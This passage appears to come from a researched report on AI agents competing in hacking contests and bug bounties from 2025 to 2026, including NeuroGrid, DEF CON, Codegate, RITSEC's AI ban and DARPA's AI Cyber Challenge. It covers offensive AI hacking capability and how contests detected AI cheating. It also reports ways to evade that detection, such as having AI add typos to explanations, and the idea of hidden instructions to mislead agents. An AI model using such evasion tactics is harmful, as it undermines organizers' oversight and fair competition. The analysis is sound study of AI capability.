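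The later report also calls the ranks "independent HackerOne validation", and a banner on the same page calls FireCompass the "#1 AI on HackerOne". Programs on HackerOne judged the individual bug reports. But FireCompass's press release states that HackerOne did not verify or endorse the announcement, and HackerOne lists no leaderboard for AI systems.

### HACKBOX.AI's claim to first place

HACKBOX, another company that sells automated penetration testing, claimed a higher rank but published much less evidence for it. Its *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (January 2026) announced that its product HACKBOX.AI had come first in the platform's "monthly overall rankings" for the fourth quarter of 2025. This was HACKBOX's own press release, although the title suggests that HackerOne issued it.

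It is unclear which ranking this was. HackerOne lists no leaderboard with that name, and "monthly" does not fit a result for a whole quarter. The release also describes a ranking based on skill at finding flaws, report quality and "overall engagement", whereas HackerOne's main leaderboards use reputation. The split was already in force, so an "overall" first place could still have been first among companies only.

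The release gives no number of reports, accepted or otherwise, and no severity ratings or targets. It says the product automates the whole process from gathering information to exploiting a flaw, but does not mention the human check that HackerOne requires. A second release from HACKBOX (2026), five days later, repeats the claim without adding data. Neither release cites confirmation by HackerOne.

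## Contests that put AI agents and human teams on the same challenges

Capture-the-flag contests allow a closer comparison between AI systems and people than HackerOne does, because every team gets the same puzzles. Participants on HackerOne choose their own targets, and the site's main rankings now separate companies from individuals. Since March 2025, several Jeopardy-style capture-the-flag contests have let AI agents compete against human teams or try the same challenges in a parallel event.

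### AI vs Humans, March 2025

Palisade Research, which studies how dangerous AI systems could be in an attacker's hands, held the first of these contests with Hack The Box, a hacking training platform. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a 48-hour contest with 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Teams could solve all of the challenges on their own computers, which made it easier for agents to take part. Palisade aimed for a difficulty at which one of its existing agents would solve about half.

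The agents did much better than that. Of the seven in Palisade's results, four solved 19 challenges, one solved 18 and two solved 14. CAI, the agent whose developer had disputed XBOW's claim to full autonomy, ranked highest of the seven, in 20th place.

Petrov and Volkov describe CAI's 20th-place finish as both the top 5% and the top 13%. The first figure is out of all 403 registered teams, and the second is out of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. The second is fairer, since many of the other 245 teams may have signed up and never opened a challenge.

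CAI's rank also depended on a single challenge. According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. CAI solved 19 challenges and ranked directly behind those teams, ahead of every other team with the same score, because speed broke ties. All the agents failed the same challenge, which only about 14% of the human teams solved.

Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges, while Palisade's table lists seven, four of which solved 19. Anthropic, which entered its model Claude, also counts eight AI teams and places Claude 30th overall and fourth among them. That would put three AI teams above Claude, but Palisade's table shows only two above 30th place. The table therefore seems to leave out one agent that solved 19 challenges, which would explain both differences.

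Custom engineering made little difference on these puzzles. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent's software. Palisade entered Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, with a prompt for CTFs and finished one place below CAI. Anthropic's own entry started 32 minutes late because the employee running it was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

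The entrants were not a representative sample of AI hacking systems in early 2025. Palisade invited nine startups that sold such systems, and none took part. Petrov and Volkov suspect that some had no need to, because they could already point to customers or a high bug bounty rank.

### Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025

A week later, Palisade added an AI track to Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger annual contest on Hack The Box with 62 challenges in a wider range of fields. CAI solved 20 of them and placed 859th among 8,129 registered teams. That was just outside the top 10% of all teams, but within the top 22% of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge.

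Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had solved 19 of 20 challenges the week before, solved 5 of 62. About two-thirds of the 62 required an agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. A low score can therefore result from the software around a model as much as from the model.

CAI had a different handicap because its developers stopped it after three hours, according to their later paper, also titled *Cybersecurity AI*. It ranked 22nd at that point, but many human teams had barely begun. Its 859th place compares those three hours with several days of work by other teams. Neither rank shows how many of the other 42 challenges CAI could have solved with more time.

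Petrov and Volkov also used the contest to estimate how long a task the agents could handle. They timed people from first opening a challenge to submitting its flag, and found that the agents succeeded half the time on challenges that took a median participant about an hour. The estimate applies to the agents of March 2025, and newer models can handle much longer tasks.

### Claude in student and beginner contests

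Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in the first half of 2025. Claude's best result was at picoCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for high-school students. It solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th of 10,460 teams, of which 6,533 had solved at least one. It progressed slowly while a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window, and much faster once it could use a standard set of hacking tools directly.

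Claude also competed in two defensive contests, the qualifier and regional final of the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams keep a network running while the organizers attack it. Claude came 10th of 28 in the qualifier and 6th of 9 in the final. These rankings overstate its performance, because the attackers targeted it less aggressively in the qualifier and it did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras in the final. One server in the final played a text-art animation of an aquarium at every login, which filled Claude's working memory and made it lose track of its task each time.

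Claude's run in a contest for technology companies, hosted by Airbnb, shows how misleading an early rank can be. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and fell to 39th of about 180 teams. (It solved nothing at two expert contests, PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier.)

### NeuroGrid, November 2025

Hack The Box ran a larger comparison, NeuroGrid, from November 20 to 23, 2025. Human teams and AI teams received the same 36 challenges, spanning nine fields, in separate events. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, covers the 958 human and 120 AI-assisted teams that tried at least one challenge.

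The main result is the ratio between the AI and human solve rates, where a solve rate is the share of teams that solved a challenge. The numbers of teams in the lower three rows are estimates based on the percentages.

| Teams compared | AI-assisted teams | Human teams | AI solve-rate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 958 | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% of each side | about 30 | about 240 | 2.84 times |
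| Top 10% | about 12 | about 96 | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | about 6 | about 48 | 1.69 times |

The best human team nevertheless solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. This does not contradict the last row, which compares group averages, because most of the 48 or so leading human teams did worse than the winner. There were also eight times as many human teams as AI teams, which made one exceptional score more likely. The AI average in that row is based on only about six teams.

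The overall figure of 3.2 depends heavily on how Hack The Box calculated it. For each challenge, the company divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate, then averaged these ratios. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve an easy challenge, while 5% and 1% solve a hard one. The ratios are 1.5 and 5, which average 3.25. But the AI teams' average solve rate across the two challenges is 32.5%, only 1.6 times the human teams' 20.5%. Hack The Box chose this method to keep the most popular challenges from dominating the result, but it gives great weight to challenges that hardly any human team solved.

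Teams that solved nothing also widened the gap, because they made up 54% of human teams and about 27% of AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the averages to roughly 20% and 7%. Much of the 3.2-fold gap therefore reflects how many people signed up, tried a challenge and gave up.

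The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium challenges, at 3.89 times, and smaller on very easy ones (2.40) and hard ones (2.97). By field, it ranged from 1.68 times in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding. Hack The Box says elite human teams were near parity in coding and reverse engineering, but it gives ratios of 2.09 and 2.17 for those fields, which would mean the AI teams' solve rate was about twice as high. The best human team solved three challenges that no AI team did.

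Hack The Box reports that the top AI teams took about a quarter as long as the top human teams, and that AI teams as a whole were 43% faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes the AI teams overall as marginally slower on average. A few very slow AI teams could explain the difference, because they would raise an average but barely change the medians that Hack The Box used.

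### Who entered NeuroGrid and what they did

Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest controlled comparison of its kind. All teams faced the same challenges, but they weren't randomly assigned to the human or AI side. A human team only had to register and start. An AI team needed an agent that could connect to the platform's software, so at least one member probably had some technical skill. The prizes, worth $50,000 in AI credits, also gave people who build agents a reason to enter. The AI side may have done better partly because its members were more capable or more committed, and the published figures aren't enough to separate this from the effect of the AI.

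The company's advice to employers has the same problem. The company uses the whole field to represent early-career staff and the top 25% to represent mid-career staff, but it formed these groups from contest results and reports nothing about the members' experience.

AI teams also had human help, although Hack The Box mentions only "human-in-the-loop oversight" and does not measure it. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes one entry in detail, an agent called BoxPwnr that came fifth among the AI teams. 0ca says the human role was purely supervisory and consisted of starting the agents, noticing when they stopped and prompting them to try something else.

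According to the account, 0ca began with a free model, which solved eight challenges, and then tried stronger models on the rest. For five challenges, 0ca switched to what the account calls a more interactive approach, using a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. On the last day, another agent with a newer model solved four more, two of them rated hard. Choosing the next model and sending agents back to work is a form of steering, even if 0ca solved no puzzles by hand. 0ca also held back at first to save money, so the final score partly reflects 0ca's budget.

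CAI won the AI event, and its developers report that it captured 41 of 45 flags. The contest had 36 challenges, of which the best AI team solved 32, and some challenges contained several flags. 0ca mentions one with five, which accounts for four of the nine extra flags, so other challenges must have held the rest. If each of the four flags that CAI missed belonged to a different challenge, it completed exactly 32. The *Cybersecurity AI* news page of CAI's maker, Alias Robotics, gives the result as "41 of 45 challenges", although the contest had only 36.

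### The 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark

By 2026, agents were also competing inside human teams. At that year's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box's contest for companies' security teams, 54 teams had accounts for AI agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one such account, compared with 33 of the top 100.

Hack The Box itself says that the association does not prove that agents caused these teams' high rankings. A team with skilled staff and a large budget is more likely to set up an agent, and it would probably rank high without one.

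The other figures don't settle the question either. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so some of the 17 teams may have had an agent that did nothing. Agent accounts earned 4.6% of all points, but the company doesn't say how much they contributed to the top 25. Team members could also use AI and submit the flags from their own accounts, so 4.6% may understate AI's role. A better test would give agents to randomly chosen teams, or at least compare the same teams with and without them.

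Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, calls NeuroGrid the cleaner test. NeuroGrid separated AI-assisted teams from human-only ones, although teams chose which group to compete in there too.

### Students with an AI assistant, and agents without students

A study at a university contest compared people using AI with autonomous agents more directly. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed 41 of the 95 players at a 24-hour event on campus. They gave these players a chat assistant based on Claude models and recorded their conversations with it. A security firm helped write the 17 challenges for the event, so the solutions could not have been in any model's training data.

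The players used the assistant differently than they had expected. Before the contest, 80% predicted they would work with it by trial and error, and most said they would want to understand its code before running it. In practice, they most often pasted in a whole challenge with a request such as "solve this". They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested, and typically gave it the output within 23 seconds. Players with more AI experience wrote fuller prompts and succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less.

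The researchers also ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, testing each with three Claude models. The best combination, a company's proprietary agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges. In about four hours of running time, it scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams.

The cost of using the model is $96.32 in the study's introduction but $95.32 in a later passage, and the second figure fits the spending by category better. More than half went on five miscellaneous challenges, two of which the agent solved. The total includes failed attempts on the other challenges, but not the cost of developing the agent or running the other 11 combinations.

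Some of those combinations did very badly. The same proprietary agent scored only 1,100 points with the older Haiku 3.5 model, and the weakest entry solved only one challenge. Someone entering a real contest would have to choose a combination without knowing which of the 12 would do best. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the players' poor prompts often held the AI back more than its reasoning did. The agents' success with the same models supports this, but the agents could also run commands themselves, while players copied many of them back and forth. In addition, 17 of the 41 players in the study had never entered a CTF, so the human teams were not an elite field.

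The researchers then asked the proprietary agent's developers to retry its five failed challenges with occasional human help. In one case, the agent had wasted its budget trying to open a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. With human help, the agent solved two more challenges, and its score rose to 5,700, higher than any human team's. But the agent was retrying challenges it was already known to have failed, so this result is not equivalent to winning the contest.

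### Are Jeopardy contests solved?

CAI's developers, who sell a paid version of their system, make the strongest claim about these contests. Their paper *Cybersecurity AI* describes Jeopardy CTFs as "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents", based on CAI's results in five contests in 2025.

| Contest | CAI's highest rank | Final rank | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 6 | 20 or 21 | 19 of 20 challenges |
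| Cyber Apocalypse | 22 | 859 | 20 of 62 challenges |
| Dragos OT CTF | 1 | 6 | 32 of 34 challenges |
| UWSP Pointer Overflow | 14 | 21 | 11,500 of 16,000 points |
| NeuroGrid (AI teams only) | 1 | 1 | 41 of 45 flags |

CAI won only NeuroGrid, where it was not ranked against people, and it did not solve every challenge in any of the five contests. Its developers attribute the lower final ranks to planned pauses. That explanation is reasonable for Cyber Apocalypse but weaker for the Dragos contest, a 48-hour event about industrial control systems that drew more than 1,000 teams (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). CAI briefly led that contest after seven hours, but its score stopped rising after about 20 hours, and the developers did not pause it until hour 24.

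Two of the paper's claims about speed are also weak. It reports that CAI reached 10,000 points in the Dragos contest 37% faster than the average of the five best human teams. But that average includes one team that took over 20 hours, and CAI was only about ten minutes ahead of the fastest human team, after nearly five and a half hours. For NeuroGrid, the paper says CAI needed 64 minutes for a score that took human teams more than 24 hours, but earlier it attributes the 24-hour figure to 0ca, another entrant in the AI event. The claim that CAI is 20 times faster than people depends on this mistake.

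The developers concede that about 5% of challenges still can't be automated. That figure is optimistic, since CAI missed over a quarter of the points at Pointer Overflow. They predict that with more time, CAI would have solved the remaining challenges there at the same pace, but those were probably the hardest, and CAI had already stopped making progress at Dragos.

Results from harder contests are similar. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three events by pasting challenges into ChatGPT or using OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams in the qualifier for ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated contests, and finished in roughly the top tenth in the other two. It solved only ten challenges across all three events, but a team can rank high in a hard contest with a few solutions because most teams solve even fewer.

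The evidence that the format is solved became much stronger in 2026, at least for student contests. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that all of the top 50 teams at picoCTF 2026 solved every challenge. In the five previous years, the teams ranked 6th to 50th had solved between 71% and 92% of the hard challenges. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The organizers could rank the leading teams only by how quickly they finished.

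Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, but their data do not show which teams used it. Whatever the cause, scores at picoCTF no longer distinguish the best teams from one another. Professional contests show signs of this too. Hack The Box reports that 15 teams solved every challenge at its 2026 benchmark, up from three the year before, although it warns that the number and mix of challenges had changed.

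CAI's developers want organizers to replace Jeopardy contests with attack-defense ones, where teams have to respond to each other. Organizers can also keep the puzzles and exclude AI, as the Swiss university EPFL did at the final of its LakeCTF, where ten teams competed in person and could not use language models (EPFL, 2026).

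## AI at DEF CON, Codegate and other top contests

In April 2025, Claude still could not solve challenges in the hardest contests. Three weeks after Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs Humans, Anthropic entered it in PlaidCTF, which Carnegie Mellon University's hacking team runs for expert players. Claude made many attempts but solved nothing. A week later, it also solved nothing in the online qualifier for DEF CON CTF, whose final in Las Vegas is among the most prestigious in the field.

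Claude's score of zero at PlaidCTF is weaker evidence of its limits than it looks. Anthropic points out that about 70% of the teams also solved nothing, so Claude did no worse than most of the field. The score also doesn't measure how close Claude came to solving any challenge.

AI had begun to matter by the DEF CON final that August, which Debono calls "an early warning shot" for the contests of 2026. A joint team that included Carnegie Mellon's players won its fourth title in a row, which the university counts as its ninth.

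By spring 2026, some players thought nobody could place well any longer without letting AI solve at least some of the challenges. A blogger at sylvie.fyi (2026), who helped run a contest that year, recalls that nearly all their friends agreed on this after a qualifier held by DiceGang, a well-known team.

Sixteen teams solved every challenge in the 2026 contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. At least 25 teams solved each challenge, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a competitor's account. The competitor writes that the top ten teams had fully automated their solving, and that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could handle everything except a few puzzles about searching public sources. The competitor came fifth in 2025 while playing alone, and guesses that they would have placed 75th in 2026 without AI. They say the challenges had not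 become much easier.

### DEF CON CTF 2026

The conference gave its 2026 contest to new organizers, Benevolent Bureau of Birds, made up of the players who had won the previous four finals. Their online qualifier, held from May 22 to 24 in the Jeopardy format, drew 686 teams for 12 places in the final.

Lee Kyung-tae (2026), a reporter for the South Korean news agency Newspim, writes that the qualifier restricted solving by AI alone and penalized it in the evaluation. The final allowed AI without limits. Lee does not say how large the penalty was, so it's unclear whether an entry by AI alone could have qualified.

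The Brazilian team pwn de queijo declared its AI policy for the DEF CON qualifiers as "HumanLedAi", according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), a post from a student group at the Federal University of São Carlos. The rules allowed AI help as long as people led the work. The team had about 73 participants from universities and hacking clubs, and came 28th with 20 solved challenges.

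The post describes two challenges in detail. The first was a 20-second radio recording that supposedly came from the handheld devices students use to answer quizzes in class. The players worked out how the signal jumped between frequencies and isolated 68 short tones. An agent then found that the tones fitted a grid of 32 values, and for a while the team assumed each tone was one of 32 symbols.

When this produced nonsense, the players handed the search to agents, which tried many ways of sorting and decoding the tones without success. The team had assumed that the signal would contain student numbers, as a real quiz device's would, but each useful tone stood for one character of text on a much finer scale. The agents could test combinations faster than the players, but they worked from the same wrong assumption.

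The team solved the second challenge with one necessary step from an agent. The organizers had provided photographs of paper strips printed with pieces of internet traffic. Team members typed in the characters by hand through the night, but the strips left out the part they needed most, an administrator's session code. One player noticed that a checksum, a number calculated from the whole message to reveal errors, limited what the missing characters could be. Two attempts to use it failed because the players had the wrong time for the message. Another player asked an agent to infer the time from other timestamps, and its answer left few enough possible codes for the team to test.

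People steered this solve and had the main idea, while the agent filled a gap. But it is only one of the team's 20 solves, presumably chosen because it was interesting. Agents may have solved simpler challenges with much less help.

The final ran from August 7 to 9 and combined two formats, attack-defense and king of the hill, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026). In king of the hill, teams compete repeatedly on the same task and score points based on their current rank. Official play lasted about 16 and a half hours, but teams could keep looking for flaws overnight.

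Blue Water, a combined team with nine members from Georgia Tech, won with 578,103 points, 27% ahead of the Korean team 0x4b52, which had 454,797. SuperDiceCodeLovers came third with 425,686. Georgia Tech does not mention AI in its account of the win, but it does describe one automated service, which doctoral student Kevin Stevens built and maintained. A new rule let teams recover part of the points for a stolen flag by finding that flag in recorded network traffic, and the service managed this for Blue Water.

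The final allowed any use of AI, so its ranking compares teams combined with whatever tools they used. Blue Water's victory therefore doesn't show that people still beat agents at this level or that agents were responsible for the win.

AI Village held a contest for AI agents at DEF CON a year after the conference hosted the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge for autonomous systems. About 200 teams took part, Seoul Shinmun reports, and a group from the Korean security company SK Shieldus came fifth. The group adjusted its agent for each type of puzzle and used each puzzle's points and difficulty to decide which the agent should attempt first.

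The other was the Car Hacking Village's contest, where teams attacked electronic control units and actual vehicles. The vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) says in a press release that it came first among 83 teams and solved every challenge in the first 25 of the 50 hours. Its staff had several agents search for flaws at once, then reviewed the findings and chose what to do next. AUTOCRYPT had come third the year before, so it was already a strong team, and the release doesn't show how much the agents added.

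### An agent in the Codegate final

Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul, entered an AI agent as a separate competitor in the top-level final of its 2026 edition, held on July 23 and 24. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and the contest's organizers built the "AI hacker", which The Korea Times (2026) calls an autonomous agent and a special guest. It received the same puzzles as the human teams in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest, according to Jung (2026), in *International Hacking Contest Codegate Opens on the 23rd*, a Korean preview of the event.

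The agent finished 18th in the general division (Yoo, 2026, *'AI Hacker' Places 18th in Its First Hacking Contest*), for which twenty teams from eight countries had qualified (Park, 2026, *Codegate 2026 Ends with 3,333 Participants from 88 Countries*). It beat only two or three teams, depending on whether the organizers counted it among the twenty or ranked it as an additional guest, though those teams had all come through an international qualifier.

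The Codegate agent ranked much higher on the first day than at the end. Kim (2026), reporting from the hall in *KAIST's AI Hacker in 7th Place*, wrote that the agent was seventh and that the ranking kept changing. Claude also fell back after a fast start at the Airbnb contest in 2025. The Codegate agent may likewise have finished the puzzles it could solve while the human competitors continued with harder ones. Its final rank alone does not show how many it solved.

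Yoo reports that strategies for combining several AI models decided who won, so the agent was probably competing against experts with agents of their own. Its 18th-place finish suggests that those experts still added a lot. The winner was BunkyoWesterns, a Japanese team that also supplied members to Blue Water for DEF CON two weeks later.

In 2026, Anthropic entered a team made up only of AI agents in a cyber defense contest for college students. The team finished seventh of 11 with little help from employees, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Dakota State University won.

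Each student team had eight members, while Anthropic's had as many as 32 agents. Two attackers, who used closely supervised agents themselves, concentrated on the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students. The AI team's rank depended partly on how skilled these two were compared with their colleagues, so seventh place is only a rough measure of how it compares with the students.

### Contests that banned or separated AI

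Some organizers wanted to rank people, not AI agents. UMassCTF (2026), a contest at the University of Massachusetts, explains that agents solve the easy and medium challenges on their own, and that teams who dislike this use agents anyway to keep up. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* adds that beginners lose the motivation to learn and that authors lose the motivation to write new challenges. Contests adopted rules ranging from a separate ranking to a complete ban on AI.

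| Contest | Rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| LakeCTF | No generative AI, not even code completion | None; the organizers rely on trust |
| BYUCTF | No AI to solve challenges | Organizers remove teams they judge to have cheated |
| RITSEC | No AI to solve challenges, but general questions allowed | Organizers check speed, explanations and wrong flags |
| UMassCTF | A separate division that allows chatbots but no autonomous agents | Honor system, no prizes in that division |
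| KalmarCTF | A separate ranking for teams that declare little use of AI | Teams police themselves, no prizes |

RITSEC, a contest at the Rochester Institute of Technology, made the most thorough attempt to enforce a ban. Players could ask a chatbot to explain a concept, but could not give it any challenge files. They also had to submit every flag as soon as they found it, so a team that submitted many flags within minutes could not claim that it had been saving them.

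The lead challenge designer, who writes at sylvie.fyi, wrote 12 of the 36 challenges. Several were meant to take a capable person 20 to 30 minutes and an AI almost no time. In one, a web page's styling code acted as a small computer. Players had to notice this, work out what kind of computer it was, extract its program and solve the puzzle inside. Many teams finished in under ten minutes. The organizers treated such speed as a reason to look closer, but never as sufficient proof of AI use.

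The organizers next asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. Teams that had done the work usually responded with enthusiasm and opinions about the challenge. Most of the others sent perfectly formatted text and scripts that looked machine-written. The organizers disqualified teams over their explanations only when the text was blatantly AI-written.

Invented flags were the clearest evidence. An AI that knows the flag format but can't solve the puzzle will often guess a flag that fits the puzzle's theme. A player who submits the guess reveals that nobody read the AI's reasoning, because a person could not have arrived at that particular wrong answer. Most of the disqualifications resulted from such guesses.

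RITSEC disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams, or roughly 13%. The organizers mostly examined the top of the scoreboard, so this is not an estimate of how many teams used AI. Of the 50 highest-ranked teams on CTFtime, 36 took part, and RITSEC disqualified 28 of them (78%). That figure gives a better idea of how common AI was among strong teams, though it could still be too low because the other eight may have used AI more carefully.

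False accusations are harder to count, because the organizers who removed teams also decided the appeals, and most removed teams never appealed. About twenty did, and one succeeded. On some teams, one or a few members had broken the rule and lied to the rest. Two other teams appeared to be run by people at AI companies, one at Anthropic and one at Z.ai, a Chinese developer. In response to the complaint, someone at Anthropic said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat.

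The organizers of BYUCTF, at Brigham Young University, had to remove 65 teams, including the first 21 on the scoreboard, before they had ten they considered honest, according to camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026). The author, who helped run the contest, had expected to remove five to seven of the top 25.

Not all of the 65 had used AI. Many had opened a second account to get around the limit on guesses in some puzzles, by far the most common offense unrelated to AI. The post does not give separate counts for the two groups, and its author concedes that AI use was often hard to prove. The organizers had disqualified very few teams the previous year, but the author admits that they may not have been looking.

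Agent use can also show up in logs. At picoCTF, Kearns and colleagues found automated scans of the contest's systems and wrong flags submitted faster than a person could enter them. This behavior suggested that some players were running agents they could not fully supervise, and some of it led to disqualification.

All of these methods work best on careless players. An agent that checks its flags before submission won't submit invented ones, and a team can wait before it submits a solution. In *CTFs and AI*, cryptax writes that players can also avoid detection by having the AI add typing errors to a written explanation or prepare a talk that a person then rehearses. In 2026, NorthSec asked players to report any AI use along with each flag, but depended on their honesty. RITSEC's organizers considered hiding instructions in the challenges to mislead agents, but decided that any competent agent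 would ignore them. According to sylvie.fyi, even the methods that worked probably won't last.

For these reasons, LakeCTF chose not to enforce its ban at all. Its organizers argue that contests have always relied on trust, because teams could also share flags or get outside help undetected. Holding a contest in person does not entirely solve the problem, because players who use their own computers could run a language model offline. A venue that supplied the computers could prevent this, but LakeCTF's organizers value letting people use their own tools.

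UMassCTF tried to remove the reason to cheat by offering prizes and CTFtime points only in its regular division, which allowed agents. Its other division had the same challenges but didn't allow agents. A team that avoided agents could still earn CTFtime points by entering its flags in both divisions, but CTFtime would then rank it against teams that used them. STARPWN, another contest, bans only entries in which AI does most of the work. Its rules call AI tools "impossible to police reliably", but the organizers can demand a live explanation from any team.

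### What an open ranking still measures

*The CTF scene is dead*, a May 2026 essay by a player from TheHackersCrew, one of the top international teams, argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. In Debono's view, a Jeopardy ranking increasingly measures a team's budget for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Pwn de queijo, for instance, thanked the electronics company Xiaomi for supplying tokens for the DEF CON qualifier.

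A team's ranking reflects how well it builds and directs its agents, as well as its budget. An open contest can still measure the combined performance of people, software and budget. That may be useful to a company hiring a whole security team with its tools, but much less so to one assessing a single applicant.

Debono argues that once agents can solve nearly all the puzzles in a Jeopardy contest, the remaining differences between teams come mostly from luck and spending, because a team either solves a puzzle or doesn't. Speed can break ties, but if agents do the solving, it also depends mostly on luck and spending.

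KalmarCTF and LakeCTF have tried one remedy, which is to let a puzzle's value fall much further as more teams solve it. Suppose agents solve 30 puzzles for every team, and one team also solves a puzzle that no other team can. If values fall from 500 to a minimum of 100, the 30 common puzzles are together worth 3,000 points and the rare one 500. If values fall from 1,000 to 10, the common ones are together worth 300 and the rare one 1,000, so a team could win with a single solution that needed human skill. Debono considers this hard to sustain, because the organizers would need puzzles that the next model still can't solve.

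He is also less confident than CAI's developers that attack-defense contests are the answer. A team needs several people to be competitive, and preparation can matter more than finding flaws. Teams gain points by automatically copying other teams' attacks or by disguising their own repairs, and AI can speed up this work too. DEF CON's rule on recovered flags, for which Blue Water built its own service, also gave teams a reason to automate.

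Debono prefers challenges with a graded result. In June 2026, he ran one based on a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the game communicated over the network, then write bots and cheats to beat the other teams. Everyone could use AI, but the score depended on how well a team exploited a way in, not just on whether it found one. He thought the ranking reflected effort well, though some of the competition shifted from solving problems to outguessing opponents. He does not yet know how to build similar challenges for websites or cryptography.

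Organizers can also limit the effect of budget differences by supplying the AI themselves. AI Village's contest required every agent to use a central model service, which should reduce the advantage of a team that can afford a better model. It also limited teams to five members. South Korea's AI hacking defense contest took a similar approach later in 2026. It began with 260 teams, and the 40 finalists worked with four Korean-made models, according to Ahn (2026), in *Ministry Holds 2026 AI Hacking Defense Contest Awards*. One task, kept secret beforehand, required the finalists to build agents that could analyze and solve security problems on their own. Dropper, a team from the security company AhnLab, won.

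## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. Seven of 42 entrants reached the final. The scored round began on June 26, 2025, and lasted about 143 hours, during which nobody could help the systems. In most hacking contests, a person can prompt an agent, restart it or choose its next puzzle, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result is the agent's own work. DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON in August 2025. The finalists used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

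### How the organizers planted the flaws

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final. Their group includes organizers and members of three finalist teams, and had access to the contest's database and every finalist's code.

The organizers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, in copies of real projects such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. They made most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on flaws found in the past, so that language models could not have memorized them.

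The challenge had two kinds of task. In a full scan, a flaw could be anywhere in the project, and a system had 12 hours to find it. In a delta scan, the system received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find a flaw that the change introduced. The changes with planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. Some tasks had no planted flaw, so a system could earn points only by finding a real one.

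The tasks followed the format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. Each scored task came with build instructions and at least one harness, a small program that passes an input to a particular part of the project.

### Proofs, patches and points

To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that, when run through the harness, made the program crash, hang or otherwise fail. In a delta scan, the input also had to run without failure on the earlier version of the program.

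| Submission | Purpose | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Trigger the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | Repair the flaw without breaking the software | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on a warning | Decide whether a code scanner's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Link the submissions that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three kinds of submission earned full points if made immediately and half if made at the deadline. A patch had to stop the crash and pass the project's tests, and could not change the tests or the harness. The organizers ran each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, so blocking one particular input was not enough. People also reviewed the patches after the contest.

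The organizers reduced a system's points on each task based on r, the share of its submissions that were correct. Zhang and colleagues' figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13% of its points. The security firm Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalty, which dropped it from second place to third, 8.7 points behind. Second prize was $3 million and third prize was $1.5 million.

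### One task in the winning system

Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the challenge with a system called Atlantis. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works.

Ordinary software starts a manager for the task, builds several versions of the library, and divides the computing and model budgets among the search programs. Several fuzzers then run in parallel, altering sample images and keeping and sharing those that reach new parts of the code.

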